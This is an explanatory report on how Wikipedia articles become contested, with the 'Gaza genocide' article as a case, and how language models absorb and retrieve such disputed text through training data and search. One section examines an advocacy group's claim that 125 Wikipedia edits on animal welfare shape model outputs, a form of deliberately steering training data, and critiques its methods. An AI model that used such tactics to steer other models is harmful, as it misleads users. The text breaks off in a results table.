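# How language models should answer when their reference sources are contested

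## How reference works become contested and how models use them

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely fragment of text. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, including encyclopedias, news and scholarship. Chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also search the web before they reply. Both training and search make their answers depend on reference texts. Some of these texts are contested sources, meaning that the people who write or use them openly dispute their content, wording or reliability. Readers of a chatbot's answer seldom see the dispute behind it. When a chatbot draws on a contested source, it can repeat one side's version as fact, or it can say who holds which view and how much support each has.

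Disputes over reference works are easiest to observe on Wikipedia, because the site keeps nearly every edit and discussion and lets anyone read them. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) report that Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions and over 15 billion article views a month, and they list large language models among the projects that draw on its text. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site.

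### The rules behind an article

Volunteers write Wikipedia and decide what its articles contain. The Wikimedia Foundation intervenes only in rare legal or safety cases. Editors of the English edition must follow three content policies. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check an article's content against a published, reliable source. The ban on original research prohibits editors from adding their own conclusions. The neutral point of view policy requires articles to describe disputes fairly and in proportion, without taking sides.

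Due weight means giving a view space and prominence in proportion to its support in reliable sources, regardless of its support among the public or the editors. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's two founders, gave a rule of thumb in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in a general article, even if it is true and its supporter can prove it.

Neutrality of this sort applies to how an article summarizes its sources, so if the reliable sources on a politician are harsh, a neutral article about him will be harsh too. Johnson and colleagues also separate bias from unreliability, since a government's statement may be one-sided and still be an excellent source for that government's position. They consider due weight much harder to assess than impartial tone, the other part of the policy, because it requires some picture of the whole literature on a subject.

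The policy also says that editors must not state a seriously contested assertion as fact. They should use attribution, which means saying who holds the claim. But they must not present an uncontested fact as someone's opinion, so "the sky is blue" needs no attribution. In hard cases, editors have to decide which instruction applies, and the policy gives no numerical definition of "seriously contested".

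When editors disagree about this, the easiest response is a revert, which undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. Wikipedia forbids edit wars, in which editors repeatedly revert each other, and since 2004 it has limited each editor to three reverts on a page in 24 hours. Editors are supposed to discuss the disagreement on the article's talk page instead, where they can bring in outsiders through a formal request for comment. Administrators can protect a page, which stops some or all users from editing it, and an Arbitration Committee can sanction editors for misconduct.

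Editors can also tag an article to warn readers that its neutrality is disputed. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, which gives guidance on the tag, attributes most neutrality disputes to one confusion. One editor believes a claim is a fact and infers that an article stating it must be neutral, while another denies that it is a fact or that everyone would agree it is. According to the page, the first editor's inference fails even if the claim is true, because neutrality concerns how an article presents competing versions of the facts.

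### Detecting and measuring an edit war

Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) found 1,494 reverts in the history of the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin and 659 in that of "Israel and the apartheid analogy" (counting only those that showed up both in the text and in the editors' comments). Editors often revert vandalism on popular pages, so a high count may reflect only that cleanup.

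The group therefore looks for mutual reverts. A program computes a short fingerprint of every version of an article. If version *j* has the same fingerprint as version *i* − 1, the editor of version *j* has restored the text from before version *i* and so reverted the editor of version *i*. Reverts of one's own edits do not count. Two editors are in mutual conflict when each has reverted the other at least once.

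Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, turn this into a score for each article:

*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

Here *N*ᵈ and *N*ʳ are the numbers of edits that the reverted and the reverting editor have made to the article, and *E* is the number of editors who have taken part in a mutual revert. The sum covers every mutually reverting pair except the one with the highest value, so that a dispute between two editors isn't mistaken for a wider edit war. Using the smaller of the two edit counts gives vandals little influence, because the site usually bans them before they make many edits.

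Suppose an article about a dam on a disputed border has five editors who are in conflict with each other. Ana has made 120 edits, Ben 80, Chloe 45 and Dev 30. Eli, a vandal, has made 3.

| Pair | Edits | Lesser number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 120 and 80 | 80 (top pair, left out) |
| Ana and Chloe | 120 and 45 | 45 |
| Ben and Dev | 80 and 30 | 30 |
| Ana and Eli | 120 and 3 | 3 |

The sum is 45 + 30 + 3 = 78, and *M* = 5 × 78 = 390. The paper treats articles above 1,000 as controversial, so the dam article falls short. If a new editor, Farah, makes 60 edits and trades reverts with both Ana and Ben, her two pairs add 60 each to the sum and *E* rises to 6. *M* becomes 6 × 198 = 1,188, about three times the earlier score and above the threshold. If Ana and Ben had been the only editors reverting each other, *M* would have been zero however long they continued.

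Papers define *E* differently. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) multiplies by the article's total number of editors. If 40 people had edited the page on the dam before Farah came, that definition would give a score of 40 × 78 = 3,120 instead of 390, so a score means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Sumi and colleagues tested *M* against human judgment by having people classify random samples of 30 pages at several score levels. People judged 27 per cent of the pages controversial at a score of 50, 60 per cent at 1,000 and 97 per cent at 5,600. High scores are therefore reliable, but around the cut-off of 1,000, four pages in ten are false positives. Among the 30 top-ranked articles in each of five language editions, *M* was right 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 89 per cent for dispute tags and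 61 per cent for the number of edits. The tags did slightly better than *M* in English but worse in Hungarian and Persian.

By this measure, edit wars are rare. About 12,000 of the 3.2 million English articles that existed in January 2010 scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. But they cluster on subjects people ask about. The ten highest-scoring English articles in the 2013 chapter included those on Muhammad, global warming, circumcision, and race and intelligence. The articles on homeopathy and Jesus were among the hundred most contested in English, German, French and Spanish alike.

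In the 2012 paper, Yasseri and colleagues found that some contested articles reach a lasting consensus and a few alternate between calm and edit wars, while the most disputed never settle because new editors keep replacing those who leave. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of *M*. Talk pages did little to calm the disputes. After reading the discussions, the researchers concluded that arguments were rarely settled on their merits and instead ended because outsiders intervened, editors became exhausted, or one side outnumbered the other. A quiet article may therefore reflect real agreement or only the losing side's departure, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

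These data are old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 40 controversial English articles with 40 stable ones over the years 2021 to 2025. The controversial articles had more reverts, and their talk pages more often showed disputes over sources, accusations of ideological bias and small groups of editors dominating the discussion. The score *M* is based only on reverts, so it doesn't change when an administrator protects a page and the argument moves to the talk page.

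### The "Gaza genocide" article

That is roughly what happened to the English Wikipedia article "Gaza genocide". A user created it on 29 December 2023, according to The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write for one another. By autumn 2025 its opening defined the subject as "the ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in the Gaza Strip by Israel. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) pointed out that the sentence named no source for this description. On 28 October an editor protected the page until 4 November or until editors settled their disputes, according to *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*.

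On 2 November, Wales wrote on the talk page that the article failed Wikipedia's standards and called it "particularly egregious" (quoted in Gizmodo). He objected that the opening presented a disputed allegation as fact. He suggested replacing it with a sentence saying that a number of governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had either applied the word genocide to Israel's conduct in Gaza or refused to apply it (Wilmot, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, 2026). He also advised editors to use high-quality sources from all sides and to keep reporting on conduct and casualties separate from the legal characterisation (Al Jazeera, *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?*, 2025).

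Many editors took this badly. One told Wales to "show your homework and argue your position", and he was also reminded that he was just an editor. That was a fair point, since Wales edits as a volunteer and has given up most of his special powers, including, in 2022, the power to ban editors. Wilmot adds that the editors had already spent a huge amount of time weighing the evidence when a founder told them, partly through a television interview, that the result was one of the worst entries he had seen in a long time.

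Both camps on the talk page could accept that a United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars, several human rights organisations and a number of governments have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. They could also accept that Israel denies it and that some academics and other governments reject or question the charge. They disagreed about whether the encyclopedia should assert the conclusion as fact or only attribute it to those who had reached it.

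The policy supports arguments for both answers. The case for plain assertion is that due weight depends on reliable sources, and specialists in genocide and international law have been moving towards agreement. A government that rejects the finding is a reliable source for its own position, but not necessarily for whether genocide took place. Attributing a well-supported finding as if it were just one opinion would break the rule against presenting facts as opinions. The case for attribution is that the charge has a legal meaning that depends on intent, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled on it. Scholars also use broader definitions of genocide than the one in the 1948 Genocide Convention, so plain assertion leaves the reader to guess which definition is meant.

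Wales's sentence attributes the claim, but a reader cannot tell from it which bodies apply the word, which reject it, or which group is larger. It also leaves out scholars, whose work is much of what due weight is supposed to reflect. Naming the main bodies on each side would have met his objection without losing this information.

As of early December 2026, the article still opens with essentially the definition Wales objected to, without attribution. Its introduction then names the bodies that have recognised a genocide, and further down it reports Israel's denial and the dissent of some academics and countries. South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which began in December 2023, will probably continue until at least 2029. A judgment would settle the legal question, but it would do little to settle what the encyclopedia should have written before then.

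### Critics and defenders of Wikipedia's neutrality

The Gaza article became part of an existing fight over Wikipedia. The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had published a critical report called *Editing for Hate* and followed it in 2026 with *Damage Done*. *Damage Done* alleges that bias still shapes the site and that the work of banned editors remains in place without review. It is plausible that bias persists this way, since banning editors does not remove what they wrote. But Wikipedia's definition of neutrality applies to the article as a whole. Johnson and colleagues argue that editors with opposed leanings can produce a balanced text together even when each one's contributions look slanted on their own. A banned editor's paragraph may still be accurate and well sourced, so establishing the damage would require comparing the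 surviving text with the literature it is supposed to summarise.

Organised pressure on Wikipedia comes from more than one side. Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* describes a pro-Palestinian group that coordinated edits over the chat service Discord, after which the Arbitration Committee sanctioned three editors. Tech for Palestine, an advocacy group, describes what it calls twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia in *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), and accuses the ADL, the Heritage Foundation and others of trying to expose and intimidate editors. Each organisation has a stake in the conflict it describes, and both consider Wikipedia worth fighting over. Tech for Palestine says this is partly because of what AI systems learn from it.

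Conservative critics make a broader case. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, told Reason that the Left has come to dominate the site. He considers an article neutral if a well-informed reader can't tell which side its writers favour. Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", has launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice threatened the Wikimedia Foundation's tax exemption, alleging that the foundation let foreign actors spread propaganda.

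Reason recounts a similar dispute to the Gaza one. Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump said that he had used a vulgar phrase about Haiti and El Salvador. The editor Betty Wills wanted to add that two senators who were in the room denied hearing it. Another editor overruled her because most reliable sources reported the remark as fact. This article could also have taken a middle course by stating plainly that Trump made the remark and noting the denials in a clause.

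Wales answers that Wikipedia is not at fault if its article on Trump leaves readers with a negative view of him. That position is coherent under Wikipedia's due weight policy. Wales judges an article by how faithfully it follows its sources, which may well favor one side, whereas Sanger judges it by whether it hides its writers' sympathies.

Sanger's better argument concerns the sources. If editors measure proportion only among outlets they have rated reliable, and those outlets lean politically, then articles will lean the same way even when everybody follows the rules. Wales replies that the Right has more low-quality outlets. Reading the articles cannot settle this, because any measurement of bias needs something to compare Wikipedia with, as Johnson and colleagues insist, and the choice of that baseline is open to dispute. Wales does not claim that Wikipedia is free of problems, and early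 in 2026 he was leading a working group on its neutrality rule.

### How the text reaches an answer

Wikipedia's text enters a chatbot's answer by two routes. The slower route is training. A developer gathers a huge collection of documents as they stood on certain dates, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts those documents better. The weights then hold what researchers call parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. The model cannot look up the page in its weights. It has only a tendency to produce certain statements, with no dependable link to the version they came from, the tag at the top of the page or the argument on the talk page. Later corrections to the article do not change the weights.

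Retrieval is the faster route. When a user asks a question, the system typically turns it into a search query, selects pages or excerpts from the results and adds them to the model's input before the model writes an answer. This brings in current wording and makes it possible to cite a page, but the selection can leave out important context. If an excerpt contained only the first sentence of "Gaza genocide", the input would include the assertion but not the later sentences that record the disagreement. The model can also still draw on what it learned in training, so an answer can mix that with the retrieved text.

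Because there are two routes, versions of a claim can conflict in several ways. A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues introduced a classification of these conflicts. Later work has adopted it, including *MillStone* (2025), a study of how readily models change their position when they read arguments.

A model has a conflict within memory when it has learned incompatible versions of a fact in training. The conflict shows when the model gives different answers to questions that mean the same thing. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictory information in the training data, and cites earlier work by Marjanovic and colleagues in which models were less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones. A model trained on several years of rewritten articles and on newspapers that disagreed with them could easily have this kind of conflict. It might call an event a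 genocide when the question uses that word and a war when the question does not.

A model's memory conflicts with a document when the text it is given contradicts what it learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes changes in the world or the record since training as a common cause. For example, a model whose training data ended before 29 December 2023 could not have learned from the "Gaza genocide" article, but it may receive that article from a search.

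Retrieved documents conflict when they support incompatible answers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists irrelevant noise, outdated pages and deliberate misinformation as causes. A search that returns both the Wikipedia article and an Israeli government statement denying genocide would produce a conflict without any of these causes. Both texts may be current, and each may accurately state its author's position.

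This last case shows a limit of the classification, which sorts conflicts by where the clashing texts are, not by why they clash. If one page names last year's prime minister and another names this year's, the newer page is right and the model should follow it. If two pages disagree about whether a military campaign was genocide, their dates do little to settle the question, and a model that follows the newer page will pick a side by accident. Answering from one source without mentioning the conflict is silent side-taking. The alternative is conflict disclosure, which means telling the reader that the sources disagree.

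A model that discloses a dispute must still express a suitable level of confidence in its claims. A model is well calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Attribution helps because it separates claims that deserve different levels of confidence. A model can express near certainty that a United Nations commission reached a particular finding, and much less confidence about how the International Court of Justice will rule.

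## What training on disputed text does to a model

An edit war can last for years, but a model's training data contains only copies of the article from particular moments. What the model learns from the article therefore depends first on which copies its developer happened to collect.

### Which versions reach the training data

Developers often include a Wikipedia dump, a complete copy of the site's text on a given date, in training data. The dump contains only the version of each article that stood on that date. Suppose the article on the disputed dam alternated between two versions all year, and one of them stood for 70 per cent of the time. A dump from a random day that year has a 70 per cent chance of containing that version, and the article in it will not show that the other version existed.

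Most training sets also contain older copies of Wikipedia articles, because much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and many websites republish Wikipedia. To find out which versions models had learned best, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations at every step. The researchers call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

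Models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia dump, which the dataset counts three times. RedPajama, another public dataset, includes a dump from March 2023, yet the model trained on it was best at predicting articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. These came from Common Crawl, since even a recent crawl contains many old pages. Deduplication software missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. A third dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own site but still contains Wikipedia articles taken from other sites.

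These datasets are several years old, and leading developers mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders don't know what the mix is today. If it is similar, then when editors reach a consensus late, the training data will at first contain more copies of what they rejected than of what they agreed on. Removing duplicates more thoroughly would fix this, but it would leave only one version, which the model would learn without any sign that another had existed.

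### How rival versions share the probability

Suppose a share *q* of the copies in the training data place the dam in country A and the rest place it in country B. If the model gives A the probability *p*, its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If 70 per cent of the copies of a disputed passage say A and the rest say B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. These probabilities reflect how often each version appeared, which may have little to do with the evidence for it. Real models depart from these proportions because they also generalise from the rest of their training text.

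How consistently each side words its claim also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and shows that a common test of this is skewed. Suppose half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among *N* different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*, so the correct answer beats any single error even if the model has no preference for truth. The same arithmetic should apply to disputes. If one camp always uses the same phrase and an equally large camp divides evenly among five, the first camp's phrase would get 0.5 and each of the other five only 0.1.

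Users don't see these numbers, and no single reply shows them that there was a split. If the system always picks the most probable answer, every user gets A. If it samples in proportion to probability, seven users in ten get A and the other three get B.

*Where Knowledge Collides* reproduced this situation with invented people. The researchers wrote short biographies of 2,000 of them and gave 1,000 a second biography that changed one fact, such as the person's university. They trained four small models, of 1 to 4 billion weights, on the whole set. Each model gave the second biography's version for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people, or about half. The models always chose their most probable answer, so each response gave one version with no hint of the other.

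A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated how uncertain the prediction was after each one. Uncertainty fell steadily through the middle layers. In the last few layers, it kept falling in models that had learned one biography per person but rose in models that had learned two. The conflict was therefore detectable inside the models even though there was no mention of it in their output. The researchers could also switch the answer by amplifying the 30 components that contributed most to the first version. This worked in 84 to 99 per cent of the invented cases, but in only 48 to 78 per cent of cases built from real facts.

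### DynamicQA: turning reverts into questions

The real facts came from *DYNAMICQA*, a set of questions that Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) built to study conflict within a model's memory. It has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 694 about disputed facts. For the static and changing facts, the researchers counted edits in Wikidata, a sister database to Wikipedia.

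The researchers started from Wikipedia's list of controversial articles and searched the edit histories for reverts. They kept only reverts that swapped a single word or phrase and changed nothing else. To remove vandalism, they dropped cases where either editor was anonymous. To remove paraphrases, they used a program to score how similar the two phrases were in meaning and dropped pairs above 0.98. A language model then wrote a question that either phrase could answer, and the researchers threw out questions that gave the answer away.

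Two people checked each question, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected pairs that named the same thing, such as Kanye and Ye, and obvious misinformation, such as an edit that put China in charge of the Chernobyl exclusion zone. They allowed pairs where one term includes the other, such as "Danish" and "Scandinavian". Even with the edit and its context in front of them, the checkers often disagreed about whether it made a usable question about a real dispute. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

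The method also misses much of what editors fight about. A dispute over whether to state a charge of genocide as fact or attribute it to a source rarely involves changing only one noun, and annotators had to discard any question they could not rewrite sensibly, for instance because both words were adjectives. DynamicQA mostly covers disputes over which name, number or category belongs in a sentence.

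### Semantic entropy and the persuasion score

Marjanović and colleagues wanted to know how divided a model's memory was and how far a supplied document could move it. For the first they used semantic entropy, a measure that other researchers had introduced in 2023. They asked the model each question ten times, with settings that encourage varied answers, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. Two answers went into one group if a second program judged that each implied the other. With *V* groups *g*₁ to *g*ᵥ, and *p*(*g* | *x*) as the total probability of the answers in a group given the question *x*, the score is

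SE(*x*) ≈ −(1/*V*) Σ log *p*(*g* | *x*)

If the answers form one group with probability 0.95, the score is about 0.05. If they form two groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, it is about 0.86.

For the second they devised the coherent persuasion score. The model answers the question ten times without a document and ten times with one, and the program groups both sets by meaning. With *R* groups without the document *c* and *U* groups with it, the score is

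CP(*c*) = 1/(*R* × *U*) × Σ Σ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. The sums cover every pair of one group from before and one from after. A high score means the document changed the model's output a lot, though not necessarily towards the document's claims.

The researchers also counted how often a model switched to the document's version ("persuaded") and how often it repeated its original answer although the document contradicted it ("stubborn"). The table gives results for Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, in that order, each with about 7 billion weights.

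| Facts | Persuaded (%) | Stubborn (%) | Semantic entropy, no document | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4 / 70.5 / 61.5 | 6.2 / 5.4 / 6.9 | 17.7 / 11.5 / 10.4 | 6.9 / 5.9 / 4.2 |
| Changing | 61.0 / 51.6 / 44.8 | 9.4 / 7.0 / 7.5 | 17.4 / 11.7 / 11.1 | 6.6 / 5.6 / 4.0 |
| Disputed | 63.8 / 62.5 / 59.5 | 9.4 / 6.5 / 7.4 | 19.0 / 12.4 / 10.4 | 5.6 / 4.1 / 3.4 |

All three models followed the document most often on static facts. This is awkward for search-based systems, because a fresh document is most useful for facts that change or that people dispute. The models followed the document less often on disputed facts than on static ones, by nearly 15 percentage points for Llama-2 but only 2 for Qwen2. Qwen2's entropy was the same for disputed and static facts, so uncertainty was not higher on disputed facts for every model.

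"Harder to correct" also needs care here. Half the documents about static facts contained a false answer planted by the researchers, so a model that followed those documents was being misled rather than corrected. For disputed facts, neither version was designated as correct.

### Why the disputed facts resisted, and why entropy missed it

Marjanović and colleagues propose that competing versions of a fact in a model's memory make a new answer harder to establish. As support, they measured the loss when they forced each model to produce the document's answer without showing it the document. The loss was higher for changing and disputed facts than for static ones, which suggests that a document had to shift the model further to make it give the new answer.

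That evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that had learned both sides of a dispute equally well should assign a fairly high probability to either answer, so its loss should be low. High loss fits at least as well with a model that had learned neither side. Without a document, the models answered only 9 to 13 per cent of the static questions correctly, so they had little memory of many of those facts. The static facts may have been easy to overwrite largely because they were obscure, whereas controversial articles are much more widely read and copied. However, popularity had only a weak effect in the paper's tests on facts that change over time.

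Semantic entropy was not a useful predictor of which answers a document could change, so measuring it would give a system little help in deciding how much to rely on a search. In Llama-2, its correlation with the persuasion score was 0.003. The number of times editors had changed the fact had a stronger correlation, at −0.27, but all the predictors together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation. In the other two models, entropy had small effects in opposite directions. The researchers ran this test only on changing facts, so applying the result to disputed facts is an assumption.

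One reason for the failure is that a model's uncertainty can have two causes. It may have learned nothing about an obscure mayor and give a different name each time, or it may have learned two rival names for a border town. Both produce varied answers and high entropy, but a document probably fills a gap more easily than it displaces something learned. The formula may add to the problem because it uses the raw probability of each sampled wording, so a long or unusual phrasing raises the score even when the meaning is not in doubt. This is why the reported averages run from 10 to 19, although ten answers form at most ten groups and an ordinary entropy over ten groups cannot exceed about 2.3.

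DynamicQA is now best read as evidence about older models, since it tested models from 2023 and 2024 and expected weaker effects in larger ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated its experiments on facts that change, using Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights, and the trends generally held. It did not measure semantic entropy on the Gemma models, because its own earlier reproduction, like the original paper, had found that entropy was no higher for changing facts. It also repeated the tests from MULAN, a rival dataset in which changing facts had seemed easier to update, and found that pattern only in the middle-sized model. Whether changing facts are easier to update evidently depends on how researchers choose their facts and define an update. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that results varied considerably with how the conflict was phrased, but it assumes that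 every question has one stable true answer, which leaves disputes out. The finding about disputed facts still rests mainly on the three models DynamicQA tested.

### Can 125 edits change a model?

If models' output depends on how often things appear in their training text, advocates have a reason to edit Wikipedia to influence that output. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 of their edits on 115 pages. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper presents such editing as a cheap tool for advocates, so the authors have an interest in finding that it works. They used 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, and applied three methods.

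- TrackStar compares the change to the weights that a passage would cause in training with the change that a question would cause. The authors paired 36 animal-welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B. The welfare sections took 68 per cent of the top five places for welfare questions and 52 per cent for the others, where chance would give 50.
- MAGIC estimates how much worse a model would predict a question if one document had been missing from its training. The authors trained Llama 3.2 1B further on 118 edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, in five different orders. For welfare questions, all ten of the most influential documents were the group's edits every time. For other questions, four to six were.
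- In the last experiment they trained one copy of the 1B model on the edits and another on the random passages. Perplexity on the animal-welfare text was 8.4 for the first copy and 12.4 for the second, a difference of 32 per cent. The original model scored 11.9.

These results show, unsurprisingly, that training on text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. The comparison passages were about other subjects, so the results cannot separate the effect of the volunteers' edits from that of any other writing on the topic, as Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge. They say in their abstract that the perplexity test used text held out of training, but they describe no such split in their methods section, so the model may have been predicting passages it had just trained on.

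They also claim that the edits have already shaped frontier models (the most capable ones), such as Claude and Gemini. A single document has less effect as the training set grows, but they estimate that the effect shrinks by a factor of only two to five. The estimate mainly compares a 15-trillion-token training run with a 1-trillion-token one (a token is a word or part of one). They assume that developers give Wikipedia triple weight and go through it three times, which reduces the 15-fold difference to 15/(3 × 3) ≈ 1.7.

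This calculation is based on the wrong experiment. MAGIC and the perplexity test used a brief extra round of training on the small model, not its original training, and the edits made up half or all of the documents in that round. If the 118 passages average 200 tokens each and are counted nine times, they total about 212,000 tokens, or one in 70 million of a 15-trillion-token run. Influence need not fall in proportion to that share, but the experiments don't support a figure of two to five. TrackStar did use a larger model, but its score measures how a passage would change the weights and can't establish that the passage was in the training data. The findings on old copies suggest that recent edits have even less influence, because earlier versions of the same articles, without the new sections, may outnumber the current ones.

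The paper also argues that news reports and company statements reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. This repetition makes models more likely to know about a supermarket's broken promise on eggs, but it also makes Wikipedia less likely to be the reason they know.

Even a large drop in perplexity would not show that a model's opinion had changed, because a model can become better at predicting words like "cage-free" without becoming more favourable to hens. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, makes this point. When Brazilek and Dunn matched passages for vocabulary, differences in perplexity that had looked like effects of style almost disappeared. They therefore switched to 50 questions, each with two prepared answers in nearly the same vocabulary. One answer favours animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but decides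 against it.

Brazilek and Dunn tested two models, both of which preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any extra training. Extra training on 100 short passages changed the strength of that preference. Moral language and confident claims strengthened it compared with neutral or tentative versions, while hedged wording weakened it. But most of the trained versions of the 1B model ended up less pro-welfare than the original. The effect of confident claims fell from 0.19 in that model to a statistically insignificant 0.01 in a 7B model. Brazilek and Dunn leave open whether these effects occur in full-scale training.

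If the wording of training text affects what a model learns, an article that asserts a contested charge would teach a model the position, while one that reports who makes the charge would mostly teach it that the charge exists. But hedging is not the same as attribution, and nobody has shown this effect for an encyclopedia article in a large model. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on each version of the article, and compare their answers to users.

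### Contradictions that nobody is arguing about

Models also learn incompatible versions of undisputed facts. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random statements from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024 and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3 per cent. The researchers call this a minimum because the system may have missed some, but with so small a sample the true rate of detectable contradictions could be from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent. They also report rates by subject, from 5.6 per cent in mathematics to 17.7 per cent in history, but this report does not rely on those figures because they are hard to reconcile with the overall rate.

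Most of these contradictions are slips. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, Semnani and colleagues found that 55 per cent concerned numbers, many of them off by exactly one, often in a date. One article said a French nobleman received a dukedom in 1515, while a table elsewhere dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth. About a tenth came from differing definitions, which is closer to a real dispute. The researchers did not count differences of viewpoint as contradictions, because an article saying that Alice believes the Earth is flat and another saying that Bob believes it is round can both be correct.

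An inconsistency is a clash between statements that cannot both be true, whether or not anyone has noticed. A dispute is a disagreement between people, and an article can describe one without contradicting itself. In an edit war, each version of an article may be consistent, and the contradiction appears only when a training set includes several of them. Someone can resolve the inconsistency about the dukedom by checking the original record, but no record will settle what to call a territory that two states claim.

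A model can split its probability evenly between two years, 1492 and 1515, or between two names for a territory. The probabilities alone don't distinguish these cases, though a good answer would give only one year but both names.

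## Which rival sources a searching model finds

Search can give a model a record, missing from its weights, of who uses which name for a disputed territory. Search only helps if the results include both sides. If a user asks who owns a disputed dam, for example, one side's sources can be lost at any step between the question and the text the model receives.

A search engine looks for pages whose words or meaning resemble the query. If the query contains country A's name for the dam, most of the results will use that name too, and many will take A's side. Ranking can hide any remaining disagreement. If the first page supporting country B comes ninth and the system opens five, the model receives five sources that all agree.

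Even if a page records the dispute, software that extracts its text can drop that record. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the two encyclopedias using only the paragraphs and list items of each Wikipedia article. It leaves out tables, summary boxes and the notes above the text, which made sense for a study of prose. But Wikipedia formats its warning of disputed neutrality as a table, so a chatbot that cleaned pages this way would delete the warning and keep the disputed sentences.

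An article's edit history and talk page are on separate web pages, so a system that opens only the article doesn't retrieve them. A sentence that has stood for ten years looks the same in the article as one that an editor restored ten minutes ago. A chatbot could check the edit history and talk page for recent reverts before repeating a contested sentence.

### How often search results conflict

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often search results conflict on ordinary factual questions. Their dataset, QACC, has 1,510 questions that an earlier project had labelled unambiguous. They searched Google for each question and kept the snippets from up to ten results. Paid workers who had passed a qualifying test then noted which answer each snippet supported. A question counted as having a conflict if its snippets supported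 at least two different answers.

About 25 per cent of the questions had conflicting answers in Google's search results. Those questions had 2.47 different answers on average, and a tenth of all the questions had three or more. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, Google's results gave 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

The 25 per cent figure is rough. Some apparent conflicts may come from differing definitions, such as whether a mixtape counts as an album, and the full pages might explain differences that the snippets don't. Only one worker labelled each question, and when a researcher rechecked 50, agreement on whether there was a conflict was 0.615 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. QACC also leaves out questions with more than one legitimate answer, so it doesn't cover disputes like the one over the dam, where conflicting pages are presumably more common.

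Liu and colleagues then gave the questions and snippets to three models. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the reference answer exactly.

| Model | No conflict (%) | Conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium, trained on answers | 51.3 | 44.4 |
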